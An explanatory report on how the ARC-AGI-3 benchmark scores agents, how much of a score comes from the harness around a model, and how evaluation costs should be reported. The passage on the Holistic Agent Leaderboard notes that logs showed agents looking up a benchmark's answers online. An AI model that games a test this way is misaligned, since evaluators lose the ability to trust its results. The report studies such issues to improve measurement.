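Scoring each level separately prevents long levels from dominating the score. In vc33, level 6 takes people about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If ARC Prize added up the actions for the whole game, a small inefficiency on level 6 could outweigh a large one on level 1.

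### Why 1% does not mean one level in a hundred

An agent that completed every level of every game, but used ten times as many actions as the human baseline, would score 1%. A more realistic agent might complete the first three levels of every six-level game, using five times as many actions as the baseline on each. It would score 1.1%, despite having solved half the levels.

The gap is smaller for good players, but it doesn't disappear. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that completed 143 of the 183 public levels, or 78%, and scored 59.4%. The agent was usually fast, earning the maximum of 115% on 62% of the levels it completed. It lost points on the levels it completed more slowly and on those it missed, which tend to be late levels with high weights.

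People lose points in the same way. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48%, largely because more than half of the attempts on the public games ended before the last level. The formula also lowers the average of people who do finish. A player who needs half the baseline number of actions on a level scores 115%, and one who needs double scores 25%, so their mean is 70%.

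Total actions do not reliably predict the score either. *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that used 31% fewer actions per game than the previous best comparable agent but scored only slightly higher, 38.4% compared with 36%. Using fewer actions on a level improves the score only if the agent completes the level, and only until the level's score reaches the cap.

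### What the square rewards

*ARC-AGI-3* justifies the square by arguing that half marks would be too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. This is a judgement about how much inefficiency should matter, and Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence does not require it. Doubling the experience a learner needs at most halves the result in his ratio, while doubling the number of actions cuts the RHAE score to a quarter.

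Squaring can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose agent A completes all five levels of a game with twice the baseline number of actions, while agent B matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. A scores 25% and B scores 40%. Without the square, A would lead 50% to 40%. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a system can work out a whole game would probably prefer A.

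RHAE measures little of a system's performance above the human level, because a system reaches the score's cap with only about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used 51.7% fewer per level on average, and most of that lead does not raise its score. In *momom2's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, momom2 makes this point but overstates it by calling RHAE "close to a binary metric" of whether a system matches the best human. The baseline is the median successful player, not the best, and the score falls steadily as a system uses more actions, to 83% with 10% more than the baseline and 44% with 50% more.

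ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Brute-force methods still waste many actions, but the best models now get low scores mostly because they don't complete some levels. The efficiency part of the formula therefore does less to separate these models from people than ARC Prize had expected it to do once machines could complete the games.

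### A cap of 115% or 132%

The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but the paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 132% (1.15²). The current scoring page limits a level's score to "at most 1.15", and Han and colleagues give the official scorer's formula with the cap applied after squaring. The correct figure is therefore 115%, and the formula in *ARC-AGI-3* is probably a mistake.

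The cap affects how far good levels can make up for a bad one. Suppose an agent completes all of the five-level game and earns the maximum on levels 1 to 4. The baseline for the last level is 50 actions. With a cap of 115%, the agent can use up to 59 actions on that level and still score 100% for the game. With a cap of 132%, it can use up to 83.

A perfect score therefore does not strictly require human-level efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize says it does. It does require completing every level, because of the limit in step 4. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles that also uses RHAE, explains that under this limit a fast level can compensate for a slow one but not for an unsolved one.

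### Stopping runs early

Testing a frontier model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%.

This is true of the level itself, but an agent has to complete each level to reach the next. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on level 1 of the five-level game and would need 110 actions on level 2, where the baseline is 20. ARC Prize stops it after 100 actions. On level 2 alone, this lowers the game's score by less than half a percentage point. But the agent also can't play levels 3 to 5, and if it would have matched the baseline on those, the cut-off lowers its score from 87% to 6.7%.

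How often this happens is unclear, since many models that are stuck after so many actions would probably stay stuck. But ARC Prize found that models play efficiently once they understand a game, which makes late recoveries more plausible. The human testers had a time limit but no comparable limit on actions. Neither the current scoring page nor the testing policy mentions the cut-off, so it may no longer apply.

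### Trading computation for actions

Because the score doesn't count thinking, a system can use more computation to take fewer actions. It still has to try an unfamiliar key to learn what it does, but once it has a good guess at the rules, it can simulate thousands of plans and carry out only the best one. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* writes search programs in Python and sends the game a whole sequence of moves at once. In a separate test with tools, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for the game tu93, then added programs for combat and for predicting how patrols move.

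The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize says that results with such tools reflect the model and its tools together. The testers' thinking did not count as actions either, but their time was limited.

More reasoning often raises scores even without tools. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. However, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, which is higher than its score at low effort.

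ARC Prize defends counting only actions by arguing that actions measure how much experience of a game a system needs, which computing costs do not. This defence is reasonable if readers treat RHAE as a measure of one resource.

### The model from robot navigation

ARC Prize based RHAE on Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), a measure for robots that have to find their way to a goal. Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed it in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018):

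**SPL = average of S × L / max(P, L)**

S is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it fails, L is the length of the shortest possible path, and P is the length of the path the robot took. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats the original examples. A robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. So does a robot that takes the shortest path but reaches the goal only half the time. If L/P were squared, as in RHAE, the first robot would score 0.25 and the second would still score 0.5.

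The two measures also use different baselines. SPL compares a robot's path with the shortest one, which a robot can hardly take in an unfamiliar building because it has to look around first. Anderson and colleagues considered an SPL of 0.5 good in complex new surroundings. RHAE compares a system with people who also had to explore, so 100% is a realistic target.

RHAE shares some known weaknesses of SPL. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL does not penalise a robot for pausing or turning on the spot, much as RHAE does not penalise thinking. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that short paths leave less room for error than long ones, so scores on routes of different lengths are not comparable. In ARC-AGI-3, two extra actions reduce the score to 51% on a level with a baseline of 5 actions, but only to 92% on a level with a baseline of 50. The low weights of early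 levels reduce this effect where the short levels come first, as in vc33.

### What changed in April and September 2026

ARC Prize revised the RHAE formula on 14 April 2026, three weeks after launch. Until then, the second-best player on each level set the baseline, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, so a very strict baseline partly measured luck. Second, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still could not reach 100%.

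According to ARC Prize, switching to a median baseline and a cap of 115% raised scores by about half a percentage point. That figure is a poor guide to the effect on later models, because in April the best models barely got past the opening levels. If five people complete a level in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 36% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that 15 of the 25 public games received new versions on the day the scoring changed, so public scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The changelog lists no later change to the scoring.

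The revisions that made news in September were OpenAI's and did not affect RHAE. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reported that OpenAI had changed five metrics in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The original report, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), compares archived copies of the announcement.

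| Metric | Model | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% again |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% again |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% again |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
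| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the edits were fixes to give its best estimates.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had changed even earlier, from 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize's own tests with the Provider Adapter gave 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI's post reports the best result at any effort level, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one run's score with another's.

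The difference between those two runs could be luck. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, and failing only the last level of one six-level game lowers the score on the 55 semi-private games by about half a point. Luck cannot explain the much larger gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize has reported results for both since September.

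## How much of a score is due to the software around the model?

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's score differed by 36 points between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The model and the games were the same, so nearly all of the difference must come from the harness. Developers have reported larger gains with their own harnesses, but in most of those comparisons other things changed too.

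### What a harness does on each turn

A language model reads text and writes text, and it retains nothing between requests except what somebody sends it again. The harness decides what to send. In July 2026, by OpenAI's account, a turn in ARC Prize's official setup went roughly like this:

1. The harness writes out the current 64 by 64 grid as text and states the level.
2. It adds the earlier grids, moves and replies. If the total exceeds 175,000 characters, it drops the oldest.
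3. The model thinks in private, then writes a reply that contains an action. The reply can also contain notes.
4. The harness sends the action to the game and stores the reply, but throws away the private thinking.

One grid has 4,096 cells, so even a history containing only grids could hold about 42 of them. People take about 50 actions to complete level 6 of vc33, so a model that played as efficiently would no longer have the start of the level in its history when it reached the end.

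A harness can show the model pictures instead of text, accept a whole sequence of moves at once, let the model run code, or store the history outside the model's view. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the text a model has in front of it, which can reach about a million tokens, and the information it can look up. Some logs in the study reached about 320,000 lines, and the model read only a small part of them on any one turn.

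### Why ARC Prize allowed no help at launch

In March 2026, ARC Prize gave all models the same few lines of instructions and no tools, so that they would be tested like a person who arrives at the testing centre without a briefing. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a harness built for the benchmark can contain its designer's knowledge of the games, and that the score then partly measures that knowledge. It adds that "future AGI systems will not need task-specific external handholding".

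The paper separates two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. In the extreme case, the system needs no intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that replays recorded human moves and, according to the paper, scores 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 95.3%, in an entry dated the day the scoring rules changed. The official leaderboard excludes the public games because nobody can rule out this kind of preparation on games that anyone can study.

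Knowledge of particular games can also come from another model. *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 that completed all the public games and wrote manuals for them. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4% using those manuals. Using manuals well is a valuable ability, but this score is not evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash could have worked out the games alone.

Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer could train a model on thousands of lookalike games, or write advice into the harness, such as "check the corners for a picture of the goal". Keeping the test games secret gives little protection against this, because the advice may be just as useful on a hidden game.

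To support its position, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while seeing only three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. It scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could already read the games well enough, and that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

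These two results do not support the claim about unseen games, because the Duke researchers had not seen tr87 either. Their harness carried over to that game but failed on another unfamiliar one. The community leaderboard has a March 2026 entry from Fox and colleagues, who are at Duke, for an agent that searches its game logs with Python and scored 50.2% on the public games. If this was the harness that ARC Prize tested, it mainly gave the model a memory and tools, rather than advice about the games. The 0% on tr87 would then reflect the official setup at least as much as the model.

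### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI made that argument about its own model in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*, yet it scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's researchers read through its attempts and found that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

They traced much of this to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. If it worked out on turn 10 that a picture in the corner was the target, but replied only with the name of a key, it had to work that out again on turn 11. Cutting off old history made things worse, because the model also lost the evidence it could have used to do so.

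OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of deleting the start. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. It needed fewer tokens because, with its earlier reasoning retained, it did not have to derive the same conclusions again on every turn.

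OpenAI gave no separate score for each setting, so it is unclear which mattered more. It also had an interest in the result and tested on public games. However, ARC Prize later found a larger effect of the same kind with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games.

The original setup did let models write their conclusions into their replies, and the prompt included a notice that the whole reply would be carried to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a revised prompt added an explicit invitation to pass on useful context. GPT-5.6 Sol, released after Opus 4.8, still scored 7.8%, so the invitation was apparently not enough. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so they may have had little practice in writing everything down for themselves.

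### Harnesses that turn the game into a program

Other developers went much further than changing two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness modeled on physics. The language model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and what to track about them. It then writes a program that takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid.

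In a game where pieces move together with their mirror images, the program might include a rule that the left key moves each piece one cell left and its reflection one cell right. A testing tool runs the program on the moves recorded so far and compares its predictions with what happened. If a wall blocked a piece that the program predicted would move, the model adds a rule about walls. Once the program fits the record, Schema can use it to search for a winning plan. It tries all plans of one move, then all plans of two, and so on, without using any actions in the real game.

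Schema scored 99.0% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves, counting the higher score when a game was played twice. Opus 4.8 played every game first, and Fable 5 then played any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the second attempt used more reasoning effort.

Keeping the better attempt can raise a score considerably. In tests of their own harness, PRO-LONG, Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but scored 60.1% when they kept its best run on each game. The effect on Schema's result should be smaller, since Schema repeated only the weak games and only once. Schema's score also depended on the number of actions, falling from 99% to 84.4% when Fox and colleagues rescored its published Claude runs with a limit of 500 actions per game.

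The harness in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is simpler and builds on PRO-LONG. It saves the current grid in one file and logs every grid and action. The model, Claude Opus 5, can search the log and write and run scripts. When it has a plan, it writes a list of actions to another file. The harness carries them out one by one, records the results, and calls the model again when the list is empty. The harness doesn't require the model to build a simulation of the game, but the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games and completed every level, including those of bp35, a game on which Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

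Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the official 30.2% for Opus 5 to show how much a harness can add, but the comparison does not isolate the harness's effect. The official figure comes from the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test the model at only one reasoning effort level, which was not the highest.

NVIDIA reports a similar result with more caution. Its agent system AVO, which it first used to speed up programs for graphics chips, completed all 183 public levels with Claude Opus 5 and scored 100%. AVO combines a persistent memory with a supervisor that steps in when the agent keeps repeating itself without progress. NVIDIA warns that the gap between 30% and 100% does not measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and the evaluation setup also differed.

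### What each part of a harness contributes

Fox and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they kept the model and the games fixed and changed one part of the harness at a time. They started with an ordinary coding agent, which can run code and keep its own notes. Adding PRO-LONG's log, which records every action and every grid in full, raised the average score on the public games by 18 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores with different combinations of harness parts, with at most 500 actions per game.

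| Log of the whole game | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | All the usual coding tools | 24.0% |
| Yes | Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Yes | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | Reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | All the usual coding tools | 41.2% |

A model that could only read the log scored no higher than one with good tools and no log. It needed both the log and the tools, probably because hundreds of thousands of lines are too many to read usefully, while a short script can find every move that changed the score. The model's own notes mattered much less. When the harness wiped the model's files after every call, the score with the log hardly changed (40.7%), but the score without it fell to 19.9%.

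As one would expect, the log helped less in sb26 and cd82, where the current grid shows most of what a player needs to know. Both versions of the agent did well in those games. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks at once through a maze, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

These results weaken the suspicion that custom harnesses succeed mainly because their designers know the games. PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines. WorldModeler, a rival harness, has about 600 lines of instructions on building a simulator and two helper agents, and it scored 45.1% with the same model, only four points more than PRO-LONG. WorldModeler's score comes from a single run of each game, and PRO-LONG's average is uncertain by about 3.5 points. Arcgentica, which divides the work among an explorer, a theorist, a tester and a solver, scored about three points less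 than PRO-LONG with Claude Opus 4.6.

PRO-LONG also helps in NetHack, a dungeon game very different from ARC-AGI-3, so its log is hard to describe as preparation for that benchmark. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play five games in a row and scored its progress in the best one from 0% to 100%. The average score was 24.5% when the model kept the log from game to game and 13.5% for the coding agent without a log.

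But no harness makes up for a weak model. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, to play the public games with memory and code execution. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that this version reached only 5.2% with Claude Opus 4.7. Under the same limit of 500 actions, PRO-LONG scored 82.1% with Claude Fable 5, counting the better of two runs, but only 60.1% with GPT-5.5, even counting the best of five.

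### General settings and custom harnesses

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings of a provider's interface, as long as nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them.

Chollet's rule clearly permits retained reasoning and compaction, and clearly excludes Schema, whose tools assume a game played on a grid. Strands and AVO are harder to classify. They use general agents that people also use for other work, but the code written to connect those agents to the benchmark reflects the benchmark's format. As worded, the rule would exclude this code, although it may contain no more insight into the games than the official harness does.

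Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but said this was acceptable if the settings and the cost were clearly reported. The providers' models may already have been tested on unequal terms. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, the gap in July between Claude Opus 5 (30.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) is partly due to the difference between the interfaces.

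Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported results from two official setups. The Standard harness gives every provider's models the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses each provider's own methods for managing long conversations, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's testing policy allows no extra tools by default, so a model cannot write and run a maze solver in either setup unless its provider runs code where ARC Prize cannot see it.

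ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in the Standard and Provider Adapter setups at six levels of reasoning effort. Its Standard scores varied widely, while its scores with the adapter were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. On the games that Astra solved in both setups, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used half as many tokens.

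TNW drew attention to the runs with reasoning effort set to "none", where Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Without the adapter, Astra scored 35.2% at the "none" setting. If that setting turns off hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and most of the gain came from the way it keeps and condenses the visible conversation.

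### ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to November 2026

The table includes the main official scores and the developers' own results on the public games. "Standard" also covers the earlier versions of the official harness.

| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Semi-private games | Public games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% | – |
| By June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | – |
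| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | – | 38.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | – | 95.4% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | – | 99.0% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | – |
| September or later | Claude Opus 5 | Strands | – | 99.95% |
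| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not listed | 97.7% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | about 70% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% | – |

The figure of about 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on Faisal's report that the model scored about 30 points lower without the adapter. The overview on ARC Prize's results page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, although the first was obtained with the Standard harness and the second with the Provider Adapter.

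Many news reports compared these two numbers. TNW did so too, but later pointed out that they come from different tests. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models. This is still a very large gain for two months, and the harness cannot explain it.

Scores on the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable either, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* described the hidden games as harder, but the current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the earlier description. ARC Prize considers a gap of up to 15 points between the sets normal, so a public score is at best a rough guide to a semi-private one.

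### Which setup to use for which question

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under them. But these conditions hurt a model trained to rely on stored reasoning more than one that habitually writes things down. A low Standard score could therefore come from a weakness in learning the game or in keeping notes.

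The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers kept their thoughts between moves and the adapter gives a model similar continuity, without tools. It is also the better guide for choosing between products, because customers can use the same features. But a difference between two companies' scores may come from their models or from how they manage memory.

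Results with custom harnesses help estimate how much a model can do when a skilled developer builds the best possible system around it. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 between them solved nearly all the public games at a time when the best official score was far lower. Such results cannot yet show how well the systems perform on games that their developers could not study, since every ARC-AGI-3 entry on the community leaderboard uses the public set.

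None of these setups tests a model entirely on its own. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a provider may run tools behind its interface, where ARC Prize cannot see them. The paper also predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will end up behind the models' interfaces. Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which outsiders first applied to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. Memory may be undergoing the same change, in which case part of what counted as a harness in March 2026 will later count as part of the model.

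## How should the cost of a result be measured and reported?

A harness affects both the cost of a result and its score. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, while its best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000 and scored 37 points lower. Readers need both the cost and the score, because developers can often raise a score by spending more. Cost can be measured in operations, tokens, dollars, energy or time, and systems may rank differently depending on the measure.

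### The case for reporting cost

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, argued that AI researchers were "buying" better results with computation. By one estimate, the computation that went into training a leading model had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The returns were diminishing, since a steady gain in accuracy tended to require exponentially more computation. Yet in a sample of 60 papers from three AI conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues wanted papers to state a "price tag" for developing, training and running a model, and summed up the cost of a result in a formula:

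**Cost of a result ∝ E × D × H**

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of training runs researchers do to find good settings. Suppose one example costs a hundredth of a cent, the training set has ten million examples, and the researchers try 50 settings. Multiplying the three gives a total of $50,000, but a paper that mentions only the final training run would report $1,000.

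Someone interested only in capability could reply that prices fall and that expensive research is still valuable, and Schwartz and colleagues accept the second point. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to control for cost that applies even to such readers. If a task comes with a way to check answers, a developer can call a model repeatedly until an answer passes. DeepMind's AlphaCode solved almost none of its programming problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Readers therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a method is better or just had more tries.

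Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests, and compared them with three much simpler strategies. The agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, debug their code, reflect on failures or explore alternative solutions. Of the simpler strategies, "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times until its code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random on later tries. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

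| System | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, called once | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

These figures are averages of five runs. Warming matched the best agent at less than half the cost, while LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. The agents' developers had not compared them with baselines like warming, so it is unclear whether reflection and debugging contributed anything beyond extra tries. But HumanEval is easy, and Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether the elaborate methods help on harder problems.

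The argument has had little effect on how researchers present new agent benchmarks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) examined eight papers that introduced such benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that none reported the cost of running the models.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and Stroebl's group at Princeton then built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or HAL (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which records cost by default. It runs every agent on the same infrastructure, logs each call to a model and calculates what the call cost. For the paper, the group made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. This cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 per attempt. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had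 results for four or more of these models with the same harness.

Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost for each benchmark and drew the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on both. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, but their scores differed by only two points. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. In their abstract, Kapoor and colleagues say that it reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties.

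A very cheap model can reach the frontier even if it solves few of the tasks, so a place there is not enough reason to recommend it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, more than any other model, probably because its output cost $0.40 per million tokens, compared with $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. Readers also can't detect cheating from a cost figure. In the logs, the group found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online, which is a cheap way to get accurate results.

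By November 2026, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site listed 26,597 attempts. The group had stopped adding new models in order to study how reliable agents are, so the leaderboard no longer covers the best current models. Among the older results, o3 with tools and o4-mini without tools both scored 9.2% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but o3 cost $111.11 and o4-mini cost $1.74.

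The group has also declared one of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, solved. It asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which collects evaluation results in a common format, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% for $169 in the original harness. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model scored 77.8% for $87.16, and 95.5% after people corrected the automatic grading. The better harness roughly halved the cost and raised the score, so a point on a cost chart describes a model and a harness together.

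### Operations, tokens, dollars, energy and time

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | The calculations a model performs | Delays, memory traffic and the efficiency of the hardware | Anyone who has the model, but only the provider if the model is closed |
| Tokens | The text a model reads and writes | How much computation each token takes | The customer, from the provider's usage records |
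| Dollars | What a buyer pays | What the provider spends | Anyone with the usage records and a dated price list |
| Energy | The electricity a run consumes | The cost of chips, buildings and staff | Whoever operates the hardware |
| Elapsed time | How long a user waits | How many machines work in parallel | Anyone who repeats the run, though conditions vary |
| Fixed hardware and time | The most computation a system can use | How much of it the system needs | The organiser who runs the system |

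Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting arithmetic operations, because the count does not depend on the machine. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that this measure can also mislead, because two models with the same number of operations can run at very different speeds. Some operations have to wait for others to finish, and fetching numbers from memory takes time that the count doesn't include.

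Dehghani and colleagues also compared a standard language-model design with two variants. The Universal Transformer uses the same weights repeatedly, so it looks efficient if one counts weights but not if one counts operations. The reverse is true of the Switch Transformer, which has very many weights but uses only a small fraction of them for each token. A developer who reports only one measure can, perhaps without realising it, choose the one that makes a model look best.

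Speed is also ambiguous, because it can mean throughput or waiting time. A system that processes 100 requests together in one second has a throughput of 100 requests per second, but each user still waits one second. *DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, requires entrants to report both cost and waiting time, because larger batches or different hardware can improve one while worsening the other. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) draws separate frontiers for cost and waiting time. Elapsed time also depends on testing conditions. HAL runs so many agents at once that they may exceed a provider's limit on requests, so its times would not be typical of ordinary use.

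Token counts are easy to collect but hard to compare between models, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and a large model performs more computation on each one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore advises against comparing them between models. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks by token count but for only one by dollar cost, because it used relatively few tokens at a high price per token.

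Dollars are a better unit of cost for buyers than for researchers. *AI Agents That Matter* separates researchers, who want to know which methods work, from buyers, who want to know what to use. Buyers need to know the price in dollars, and proxies can mislead them. Mistral advertised its models by the number of weights active for each token. Its Mixtral 8x7B had about as many active weights as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it. Dollars are less suitable for researchers because prices change while the model stays the same. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release, although the model had not become any better at learning. ARC-AGI serves both groups, but its stated purpose is scientific, so its dollar figures are only a rough substitute for measures of computation.

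List prices are a weak guide to providers' expenses. They vary more than tenfold between providers, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research. The survey describes a proposal to report energy per token instead. Energy use reflects the physical work of computation more directly than price does, but the same model uses different amounts on different chips, and customers of a commercial model cannot measure it. Carbon emissions are even harder to compare because they also depend on the local electricity supply.

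### Frontier, budget or ratio

Four imaginary systems illustrate three ways of combining cost with accuracy.

| System | Cost per task | Accuracy | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 |
| B | $0.50 | 80% | $0.63 |
| C | $0.60 | 70% | $0.86 |
| D | $2.00 | 90% | $2.22 |

A Pareto frontier shows both accuracy and cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the usual rule that one system dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two measures. B dominates C, which costs more and solves fewer tasks. No system dominates A, B or D, so they form the frontier, and the choice among them depends on how much a correct answer is worth. On 100 tasks, D solves ten more than B and costs $150 more, so each additional correct answer costs $15, far more than D's average of $2.22 per correct answer.

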